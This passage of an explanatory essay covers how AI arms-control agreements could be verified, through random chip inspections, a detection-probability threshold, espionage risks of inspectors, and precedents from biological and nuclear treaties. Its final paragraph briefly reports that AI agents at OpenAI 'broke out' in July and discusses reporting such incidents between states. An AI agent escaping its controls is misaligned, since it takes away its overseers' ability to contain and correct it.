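If 1 percent of a country's chips are being used to break the rules, inspectors who checked 230 at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding one, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. The method doesn't work for chips that inspectors don't know about, such as smuggled ones, and it needs features that today's chips don't reliably have.

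How high the chance of detection has to be depends on what a cheat could win. Suppose that a secret programme is worth *G* to a government if nobody finds it and costs the government *C* if somebody does. Cheating then doesn't pay if

$$P > \frac{G}{G+C}$$

If the prize for cheating is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a 90 percent chance of catching the cheat. If superintelligence is worth a thousand times the penalty, they need a 99.9 percent chance, and they need to find the programme before it succeeds. Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty are strongest here. Someone who expects a smaller prize or a slower take-off can accept weaker inspections.

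Some promises, such as keeping a human involved in military decisions, would be almost impossible to check. A country could remove the human by changing its software, and no inspector could be sure that it hadn't.

IFP wants the American government to start building verification tools through a consortium run by CAISI and the industry. The consortium would test the tools on real hardware and build one data centre that outsiders could fully verify. IFP also wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements.

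### Inspectors and spies

An inspector needs to enter buildings, question staff and see what the chips are being used for, all of which laboratories try to stop spies from doing. A security officer would see a Chinese inspector in an American data centre as a known foreign agent with authorised access. The training records that prove compliance also contain the algorithmic secrets that a rival most wants.

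Such fears have caused agreements to fail before. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a deal needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes the inspected country to attack. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. They study Iraq, which had good reason to distrust inspectors because American intelligence used the United Nations' weapons inspections there in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

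The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a ban can fail without inspections. More than a hundred countries joined it, but it provided no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because they might expose biotechnology companies' trade secrets.

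Nuclear arms control went better because negotiators chose limits they could check. The first Soviet–American limits on missiles, also from 1972, applied to launchers because satellites could see them. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Inspectors came only 15 years later, when a treaty banned a whole class of missiles. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray containers leaving the factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same job outside a factory in Utah.

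Engineers later tried to let inspectors confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without learning its design. They built an "information barrier", a device that measures the warhead but shows only a green or red light. Shavit's fingerprints follow the same idea. But the host fears the device will leak secrets and the inspector fears it will give a false result, so both have to examine every part of it. Beijing's questions to Nvidia about the H20 suggest that it would distrust a monitoring chip designed in America.

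AI is also a harder case than missiles. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), find that arms control is most difficult when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and it is spread throughout the economy, and both are true of AI. The precedents therefore favour counting chips and large data centres, which outsiders can see, over limiting algorithms or what a model can do.

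The incident channel could provide some evidence much sooner, without inspectors. If agents at a Chinese laboratory broke out, as OpenAI's did in July, and Beijing warned Washington before anyone abroad noticed, Americans would have their first sign that China volunteers bad news about its AI. China would learn as much about the United States if Washington warned it of an American accident before the press reported it.
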